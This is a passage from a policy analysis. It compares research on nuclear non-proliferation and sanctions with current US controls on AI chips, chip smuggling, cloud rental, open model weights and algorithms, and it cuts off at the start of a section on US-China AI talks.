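Miller thinks the late 1970s come close to a test of whether American threats, and not only American protection, restrain countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards, which made American threats much more credible. Miller uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and measures each one's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the American troops on its soil. If protection alone explained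 restraint, dependent countries should have been unusually restrained before 1976 as well. Miller finds that they were unusually restrained after the threat became credible. Since then, he writes, only insulated and inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb.

Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, an account of his doctoral work, reports that nearly a dozen countries started new programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Some decline was likely even without outside pressure, because many of the states with both the motive and the means had already tried by 1980.

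According to Miller's theory, sanctions can work after they are imposed if the government had misjudged them. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the new laws and did not expect to be punished. Iraq and Iran may have expected American sanctions but then faced much broader ones. These last two cases are the most relevant to joint pressure, but they are weak evidence because Iraq had also lost a war and inspectors were dismantling its programme, and Iran backed down only temporarily.

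### What else changed in the 1970s

The NPT came into force in 1970, only six years before the first of the American sanctions laws. Fuhrmann warns that a comparison of the years before and after 1976 may credit sanctions with an effect of the treaty. Separating the years before and after 1970 as well would not help much, because the post-1970 and post-1976 periods overlap almost completely.

Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty on its own did not deter them. In a model that included both treaty membership and dependence on the United States, he found that each significantly reduced the odds that a country would pursue a bomb. He accepts that nobody can fully separate the two effects, because there were few American sanctions before the treaty to compare with later ones.

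The main nuclear suppliers also began to coordinate their exports in 1975, as Julia Macdonald points out in the same roundtable. Miller doubts that this explains the pattern, because export rules should have restrained buyers whatever their alignment, yet the states that stopped launching programmes were those firmly aligned with the United States. This is a good reply, but it assumes that every buyer faced the same rules in practice, and the Khan network's customers largely escaped them.

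A more basic problem is that Miller mostly infers what governments thought from what they did. Macdonald notes that Taiwan may have believed American threats but carried on because it expected to be abandoned anyway or thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that the book needed more evidence from inside the governments under pressure. Without it, a country that held back out of fear looks the same in the data as one that had lost interest.

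### How the superpowers treated states outside the treaty

Miller measures only American leverage. Coe argues in the roundtable that this leaves out the Soviet Union, and that the United States could not have sustained its own policy without it. In Coe's view, if the United States had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same.

Coe and Vaynman tested their collusion model using data on how both superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and they report that the reactions fit the model's predictions. According to Coe's summary of the American results, the United States opposed proliferation to every state after the mid-1960s, including some that it suspected of wanting a bomb but that never pursued one.

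This is useful evidence about the powers' behaviour but much weaker evidence about the effect on outsiders, because a list of reactions cannot show what those states would have done if left alone. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, but they derive this from their theory.

Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to the roundtable, lists cases in which Washington opposed proliferation in principle but did little about it. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. Carter issued waivers so that India could keep receiving reactor fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978. American officials overlooked the weapons potential of Iraq's Osirak reactor during the Iran-Iraq War, and they stayed publicly silent about a suspected South African test in 1979. Miller replies that the United States used threats and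 sanctions far more often after 1964 than before, including against allies. Both can be right, since a government can oppose every new nuclear state and still punish only some.

### Does the treaty itself reduce weapons programmes?

According to a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, most explanations of proliferation treat the NPT as irrelevant or marginal. Comparing members with non-members does not isolate the treaty's effect, because the two groups differed before the treaty existed. A government that does not want a bomb gives up little by joining. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely because they wanted to keep the option of building one. Members would therefore build fewer bombs even if the treaty had no effect.

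Researchers have studied this question in different ways and reached different answers. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with conflicting results and discusses whether statistics can settle the question at all.

In one of the more careful studies, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) used countries' wider record of joining treaties to estimate how inclined each government was to accept such commitments, then compared governments with similar inclinations. Those that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The method removes some of the selection bias, but it works less well for a government that readily signs most treaties and also has a particular reason to want a bomb, such as a hostile neighbour.

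CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains why Fuhrmann and Lupu think the treaty has an effect. They argue that it makes governments less uncertain about one another's capabilities and intentions, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics can also hold a government to its promise. The article also says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true only on a narrow reading, because North Korea had been a member for seven years when IAEA analysts concluded in 1992 that it had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs, as Miller recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended it that June, and did not complete it until 2003.

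Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) proposes that compliance rises and falls, even though the treaty's text stays the same, because governments look at the regime's track record. If a state renounces the bomb mainly because its neighbours have done so, he argues, it will become less willing to keep its promise when it sees others breaking theirs. He tested this on data about violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support. He later wrote *Signing Away the Bomb: The Surprising Success of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Kaplow, 2022).

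Kaplow's data, like those in any study of cheating, include only the violations that somebody discovered. A run of discoveries may mean that inspectors have improved, as they did after missing Iraq's programme. Neighbours may also cheat at about the same time because they face the same local danger, with little regard for the treaty's record.

If Kaplow is right, though, his result supports the assumption behind Coe and Vaynman's model that punishing a few violators keeps many other states compliant. It also suggests why studies of membership could miss much of the treaty's effect. Suppose the powers stop one country from building a bomb, and ten of its neighbours, some in the treaty and some outside it, then feel safe enough to do without one. Comparing members with non-members would show little difference, even though enforcement had restrained all ten.

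### Does supplying nuclear technology spread the bomb?

If denying technology works, supplying it should make proliferation more likely. Matthew Kroenig studied transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, which he calls *sensitive nuclear assistance*, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann examined a much wider range of help, covering more than two thousand civilian nuclear cooperation agreements. He found that countries with more of these agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats.

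Governments that want a bomb have a reason to seek this kind of help, so some of the assistance may result from their ambitions. The agreements are also a loose measure of the help a country received. According to Miller, more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

Miller looked at power reactors instead, using data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000.

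| Situation in a given year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The first pair of rows suggests that reactors make no difference to the risk, and the second that they more than double it. Both comparisons rest on about fifteen programme starts, a figure found by multiplying each rate by the number of observations. Only one of these programmes, Argentina's, started in a country with a working power reactor, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

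Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so Miller ran nine models with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls. In seven, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them. In the model that used the widest definition of an energy programme and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of pursuing weapons. In the same model, industrial capacity was associated with odds about seven times as high.

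Miller deliberately left treaty membership and foreign nuclear assistance out of these models. A reactor might lead to a bomb by giving a country an excuse to buy sensitive equipment, and holding that equipment constant would hide the effect he was looking for.

Reactors add to what a country's engineers can do, but Miller points to two political restraints that help explain the small effect. A country that builds reactors attracts attention from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

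A government that wants to seek nuclear weapons without attracting attention may do better without a nuclear energy programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be capable of making a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology in secret, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work.

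Kroenig's and Miller's results conflict less than they seem to, because they studied different things. Enrichment plants and bomb designs bring a country directly closer to a weapon, while an imported reactor under inspection mostly makes it dependent on foreign fuel. For leading powers, this favours withholding the few most dangerous items and selling the rest on conditions, as long as no other seller offers reactors without those conditions. Fuhrmann's results are harder to reconcile with this explanation, which implies that ordinary cooperation agreements carry little risk.

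### When coalitions do worse than a single sender

Most research on joint sanctions covers disputes of all kinds, few of them nuclear. It began with the finding that sanctions by several countries seemed to succeed less often than sanctions by one.

In 2000 the political scientist Daniel Drezner examined two reasons why coalitions might do badly. Members may have to weaken their demands in order to agree, or they may agree and later abandon the agreement. His evidence favoured the second explanation. Loose coalitions did worse than a single country acting alone, but coalitions backed by an international organisation did better. An organisation gives governments a reason to resist their own exporters and makes cheating more obvious. Without one, a target that sees the coalition weakening has good reason to wait instead of conceding.

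Selection affects these results too. A government that can win alone doesn't need partners, so coalitions tend to form against harder targets. Drezner also relied on a catalogue of well-known cases in which governments had mostly imposed sanctions, so it leaves out many threats that worked before sanctions were imposed.

In 2009, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan repeated the comparison with a larger data set that included threats of sanctions. They found that joint sanctions succeeded more often than those of a single country, reversing the original finding. In later work with two colleagues, they tested many combinations of variables and found that the involvement of an international institution and severe costs for the target were most consistently associated with success.

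The studies therefore reach different conclusions about coalitions in general, but they agree that sanctions work better when an institution supports them. This suggests that going through the UN Security Council helps, although Russia has bought North Korean weapons despite the Council's sanctions.

Bryan Early has studied the countries that undermine sanctions by trading with the target or giving it aid. He distinguishes governments that give aid for political reasons and at their own expense, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, from companies that trade for profit. Sanctions make this trade more profitable because they drive away competitors and leave the target willing to accept worse terms. Early finds that sanctions are much less likely to succeed when outside countries trade heavily with the target.

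He also finds that America's close allies are often among the worst offenders, because they have large trading economies and can usually assume that Washington will not punish them severely. An agreement between two rival powers would do little to stop this backfilling unless each also restrained companies on its own side. France's reluctance to limit its nuclear exports in the 1970s was an early example.

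Nuclear cases may not follow these patterns closely. A government that would change a trade law to escape sanctions might accept far greater losses to keep a nuclear programme it considers vital to its survival. Early's account of why third parties trade with a sanctioned country probably applies to nuclear cases better than any average success rate does.

### Security and domestic politics

Other scholars explain restraint mainly by what governments need or want, and give outside pressure a smaller role. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro focus on security. They argue that a state with no serious enemy has little use for a bomb, and that a weak state with a strong enemy may want one badly but can be attacked before the bomb is ready. On their account, the states that acquire nuclear weapons face real danger and are either strong enough to deter such an attack or have an ally to protect them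 while they build. If the ally's protection is reliable enough, the state does not need the bomb.

In this theory, outside pressure works only on some states. A patron can stop a weak ally from building nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw, because the ally could not survive alone. A stronger ally might ignore the threat, so the patron has to offer it more protection instead. Debs and Monteiro rely mostly on case histories, in which it is hard to measure the danger a government faced separately from its own claims about that danger.

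Their argument complicates Miller's, because the same American troops that protect a country also give Washington something to take away. Miller's comparison of the periods before and after 1976 helps separate these two effects, but only if American protection did not become more valuable or more reliable at about that time.

Etel Solingen explains nuclear choices by domestic politics. Comparing nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East, she argues that leaders who stay in power by promising growth through foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons, which would scare off both. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the army and nationalism have less to lose. She and Miller therefore predict proliferation in nearly the same countries, and Miller's description of recent proliferators as inward-looking also fits her theory.

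South Korea and Taiwan help tell the two explanations apart. Both were already building their economies on exports when they pursued the bomb, so openness alone did not keep them from starting. They gave up after the United States threatened them directly. This fits Miller's argument better, though openness probably made the threats more frightening, because leaders who depend on trade are easier to punish. The two explanations may therefore describe parts of the same process.

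### What so few cases can support

By the mid-2010s, researchers had proposed more than thirty statistically significant predictors of proliferation. In 2016 Mark Bell tested each one in many models with different sets of controls to see whether its effect held up. He also fitted models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. Most of the variables did poorly on both tests.

This is unsurprising given how few programmes there have been. A common rule of thumb is that a model of this kind needs about ten events for every variable, so fifteen programme starts allow one or two variables. Researchers have tried dozens, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

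A single country can also change a result. The first of Miller's nine reactor models, which had no controls for wealth or industry, showed a fairly large effect that was close to statistically significant. It was no longer close once he removed Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Miller also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes built a bomb (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without (38 per cent). But North Korea had a reactor under construction for about a year, and if that counts as an energy programme, the rates become 50 per cent with and 29 per cent without. On another scholar's list of weapons programmes, the countries without energy programmes succeeded more often.

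Even if the 22 sanctions cases were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. The cases are also not independent. Pakistan pursued a bomb partly because India did, so counting the two as separate evidence overstates how much we know.

Bell's analysis could easily have missed a real effect of pressure because it had so little data. The statistics can support the fairly modest claim that countries that depended heavily on the United States rarely started weapons programmes once American threats became credible. They cannot show how much of that restraint came from fear of sanctions, or how much two rival powers add by working together. Two rival powers have rarely both applied serious pressure for long, so there are almost no cases to compare.

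The data are also getting old. Miller's main samples end in 2000, and the list of weapons programmes used in his reactor study ends in 2009. China and Russia have since become more willing to help governments that the United States punishes, so an estimate based on countries' dependence on the United States in 1990 probably overstates how effective American threats are now.

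## AI controls as they work today: chips, model weights and third countries

The United States aims its controls on AI chips mainly at China, the other leading power in AI. The controls show how well a supplier can withhold each ingredient of AI, but not how a third country would respond to pressure from both powers at once. They also involve many other countries, because Chinese companies obtain chips, or access to them, through third countries.

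### Who can withhold chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the processors and packages each one with *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Epoch AI treats TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging and this memory as the three critical components. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all the memory. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the *extreme ultraviolet* machines that print the finest circuits, and on Japanese and American companies for much of its other equipment.

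The US government has direct authority over Nvidia and the American equipment makers. It relies on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for the rest of the chip supply chain. These four take no part in talks between the United States and China, but each could disrupt the supply of chips.

China makes too few chips for its own needs, so it has few to withhold from other countries. Its leverage comes from materials earlier in the supply chain. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that China makes 93 per cent of the world's supply of a type of magnet that American defence companies need. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded to this, and to American tariffs, by imposing sweeping limits on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended these measures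 for a year. Each power can hurt the other by withholding supplies, which may make both cautious about tightening controls further.

### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and much of the American equipment for making them. American equipment makers lost sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. Kissinger had faced the same problem in 1974, when American rules on nuclear exports had little effect unless France joined in.

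After American lobbying, the Dutch government had refused since 2019 to license exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China. But ASML still sold China an older type, which can make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the better of ASML's older machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. Like the members of the London Club, each government applied the understanding through its own export policy.

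Washington had unusual leverage over Japan and the Netherlands because their machines contain American technology. Under a *foreign-direct-product rule*, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with such technology. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, it added two of these rules in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from both countries, which already had their own controls. An ally could therefore keep control of its exports by restricting them roughly as Washington wanted.

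The rules were slow to take effect, which gave Chinese buyers time to get machines first. Partly for this reason, and partly because ASML was filling old orders, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

Even so, the limits on equipment and memory have probably held China back more than the ban on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei most, even though the estimate includes stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

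Chip shipments within China understate Nvidia's lead over Huawei, because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere and one of its B300s performs 6.75 times as many operations as Huawei's best chip. Rest of World's *How Jensen Huang’s exit from Nvidia impacts China’s AI supply chain* cites figures showing that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, compared with Nvidia's 678,000.

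### From one rule for everyone to separate deals

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *AI diffusion rule*, which would have rationed chips worldwide. It put the United States and 18 close partners in a first tier with few limits, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, in a third tier that could buy almost none. All other countries were in the second tier. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each of these, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s from 2025 to 2027. A country that aligned its own controls with Washington's could import up to twice as many, but could not move into the first tier. American cloud companies that the government had vetted could build beyond the cap.

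The rule offered outsiders an incentive to restrain themselves, but Washington wrote the terms alone. It also had the problem Verdier describes with uniform treaties, because Switzerland and Saudi Arabia pose different risks and want different things. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

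The US government then negotiated country by country. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, both state-backed companies, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. Separate deals can suit each buyer better, but they don't give other countries a general standard to meet.

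The United States also relaxed its controls on China itself. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) says lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, helped win renewed access to the Chinese market by December 2025. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the new licensing rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) reports a limit of 75,000 H200s per customer.

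These figures describe permitted sales, which also need Beijing's approval. According to Tan, China reacted coolly to the offer and has pushed its companies towards domestic chips. A buyer that expects its supplier to change its mind again has good reason to develop its own supply, much as Brazil decided to make its own nuclear fuel after Washington stopped guaranteeing deliveries.

### How many chips get through

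Researchers compare chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk adds up every source of compute it could identify.

| How Chinese companies get compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
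| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting chips outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst reached almost the same total by working backwards from how much compute China's AI models seem to need. The match lends the total some support, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers used two methods. They first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which came to almost 300,000. They reduced this for false or exaggerated claims, then increased it to about 530,000 for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. They also estimated the market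 inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by how much each sells, which gave about 700,000.

The assumed detection rate matters most. Epoch AI thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and it based its central guess partly on how often authorities discover tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has a good way to check this for chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. Because Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on CNAS's model, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

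Customs records provide more independent evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, although customs offices often classify the same goods differently.

A few large companies seem to account for most of the known cases. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Information has since reported, according to Rest of World, that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 chips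 into China. If this is right, Epoch AI's list of known cases is much too short. The Commerce Department has investigated Megaspeed, which says it takes American export law "extremely seriously", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could rent computing time on advanced chips did not need to smuggle them. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether the rule covered rented computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

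Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies rent more compute than they have obtained from legal and smuggled foreign chips combined. King estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything on the rental market that American AI companies have not taken, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure.

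ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is hard to reconcile with Tan's report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in Southeast Asia. Distance should matter little if all the chips training a model are in one building.

The controls have still left China far behind in hardware. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The controls have been much less successful at their stated aim of keeping the newest chips from Chinese companies. A power that wants to limit a rival's total computing may be fairly satisfied with this record, but one that wants to keep a small group from getting any advanced chips should not be, because a few thousand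 chips can easily go unnoticed in a market this large.

### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, has now tried to stop the rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. The rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so both INF Tech's and Tencent's arrangements would exceed it.

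Exporters also need a licence for nearly all advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for approved buyers, but the rule's own summary does not.

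The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Here a single power is coercing outsiders. Malaysia had already begun to adjust. Its trade minister said earlier in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

BIS has also shifted more of the burden of proof to exporters, who must obtain evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. In the 1990s Washington avoided penalising China for years by saying it lacked proof that complete missiles had reached Pakistan. The new presumption makes it harder for a company to benefit from not asking, but officials can still choose whether to enforce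 it.

The rule has three weak points. First, companies can still rent chips for recommending products or content, and American officials may struggle to tell what a ByteDance computer in Malaysia is being used for. Second, BIS has few staff to check compliance, and it had trouble enforcing its rules on physical chips before it took on rentals. Third, companies may well dispute in court BIS's claim that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that export law did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that BIS had asked Congress for new powers over remote access.

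The American government does not seem united behind the rule either. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement among departments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it is too early to say how many rentals will end. Rest of World reports that Chinese AI companies had been trying to secure foreign supplies in advance, as buyers of Dutch machines did in 2023.

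### Why nobody can recall a released model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people store copies on their own computers and share them, and the developer cannot switch those copies off. A website can remove the file, but anyone who has it can upload it elsewhere. Users can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

Running a released model takes few chips. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen could store the model, though in practice a user might run it on two standard servers with eight chips each. The diffusion rule's limit of 50,000 H100s per country would have allowed more than 3,000 such pairs of servers. Limits on chips can therefore restrict who trains a frontier model and how many copies an outsider can run at once, but they cannot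 realistically stop an outsider from running a released model.

Outsiders do not have to wait long before they can download a model comparable to the best ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The true gap may be longer, because these estimates depend on tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. But it would have to be much longer to reassure a government worried about cyberattacks.

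Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, release most of the strongest open-weight models. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed. If Washington ordered them to keep doing so, outsiders would lose very little, because they could still download Chinese models. Denying advanced weights to outsiders would therefore require Beijing's consent.

Beijing could probably enforce a restriction on releasing model weights, since the developers are under its jurisdiction. It also has legal tools, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. But its policy has favoured open release. A State Council plan of August 2025 promised to support open-source AI, and free models help Chinese companies gain users abroad whom they lack the chips to serve themselves.

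American policy has also encouraged the release of open-weight models. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 supported them, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published ones, and BIS removed the control on closed models in November 2026. The competition to supply other countries resembles the superpowers' rivalry over nuclear sharing in the 1950s. However, the superpowers could later tighten the terms on which they supplied reactors and fuel, while governments that regret releasing a model can only hold back the next one.

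A company that keeps its model weights private can cut off its users. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic models, which would have been impossible if their weights had been public. But every such suspension gives foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody can take away. Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models for this purpose.

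### Algorithms

Training methods spread even more easily than weights. When DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also described how it had trained the model, and other groups soon reproduced parts of the method. American companies now publish less about their best models, which probably slows imitators but cannot stop other laboratories from discovering the same ideas on their own.

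Better algorithms also weaken controls on chips. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, an outsider limited to 50,000 chips could do what would have taken 400,000 at the start. It might still be far behind the leading companies, which would benefit from the same ideas. But a model capable enough to help someone attack a power grid is dangerous however far ahead the best models are. Denying chips can delay a dangerous capability, but the delay gets harder to maintain as algorithms improve.

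### Who else could build a frontier model

Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer outside the two powers. It trains its own models and releases many of them openly, so it could partly replace Chinese developers if Beijing agreed to stop them. France has complicated such agreements before, by staying out of the test ban and delaying the nuclear suppliers' talks. But Mistral depends on American chips. In 2025 it announced a French computing centre with 18,000 Nvidia processors. ASML became its largest shareholder the same year, but ASML does not make the chips Mistral needs.

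South Korea is funding several companies to build national models. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK and Hyundai. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, from its programme, partly because its model had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver's use of Qwen shows how readily even well-funded developers build on Chinese weights. Korea also has leverage that most outsiders lack, because Nvidia cannot make its best chips without Korean memory. Washington would therefore have to be careful about threatening Korea.

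The Gulf states have money and energy but fewer researchers. The United Arab Emirates has developed its own models, including the Falcon series, and is building a very large data centre campus with American partners. Its chips come from the United States under licence, and American companies will run much of the campus. This gives the US government more control than an ordinary chip sale would, since the owner of a data centre can stop serving a customer overnight.

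All three therefore rely on Nvidia, and China could not easily replace it as a supplier. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. For now, Washington can deny an outsider large numbers of new chips without Beijing's agreement, as long as Taiwan, South Korea and the equipment-making countries cooperate. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, so most outsiders who want to rent compute on a large scale have to deal with one of a few companies. China could replace large numbers of the chips Washington withholds only if Huawei's production grew much faster than Epoch AI expects.

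### Comparison with nuclear material

Chips are the AI ingredient most like enriched uranium. Both come from a few very complex plants, and an outsider needs more uranium for each additional weapon and more chips for each additional large training run. But enriched uranium has few legitimate buyers and inspectors can measure it in grams, whereas Nvidia sells millions of chips to ordinary businesses. Weights and algorithms have no close nuclear equivalent. The nearest is a stolen centrifuge design, and Pakistan still needed years of engineering to produce bomb material from one.

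| | Enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of suppliers** | A few large exporters, with some other states enriching for themselves | One dominant designer, one main manufacturer, three main memory makers | A handful of developers near the frontier, most of them American or Chinese; after release, anyone with a copy | Thousands of researchers in many countries |
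| **Ease of copying** | Impossible; each kilogram needs more enrichment | Very hard; needs advanced factories and foreign machines | Trivial for anyone who has the file | Easy once published, harder if a company keeps the details secret |
| **Detectability** | Good at inspected sites, poor at hidden plants | Good for large data centres, poor for small shipments and rented time | Very poor; a copy looks like any other large file | Very poor; the knowledge is in papers and people's heads |
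| **Reversibility** | Owners can dilute it or ship it abroad, as Iran did in 2015 | Suppliers can stop new sales and rentals, but chips already delivered keep working for years | None after release; a developer can cut off access to a closed model | None once others have learned the method |

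## US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Washington can keep most outsiders from getting large numbers of advanced chips without Beijing's help, but it cannot keep powerful models from them while Chinese companies publish the weights of their own. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced that the two governments would work together to keep such models from non-state actors. No joint commitment since then has included that aim. The two governments have agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. By Bessent's account, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these understandings is a binding treaty or requires anything of outsiders.

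### Geneva and the nuclear statement

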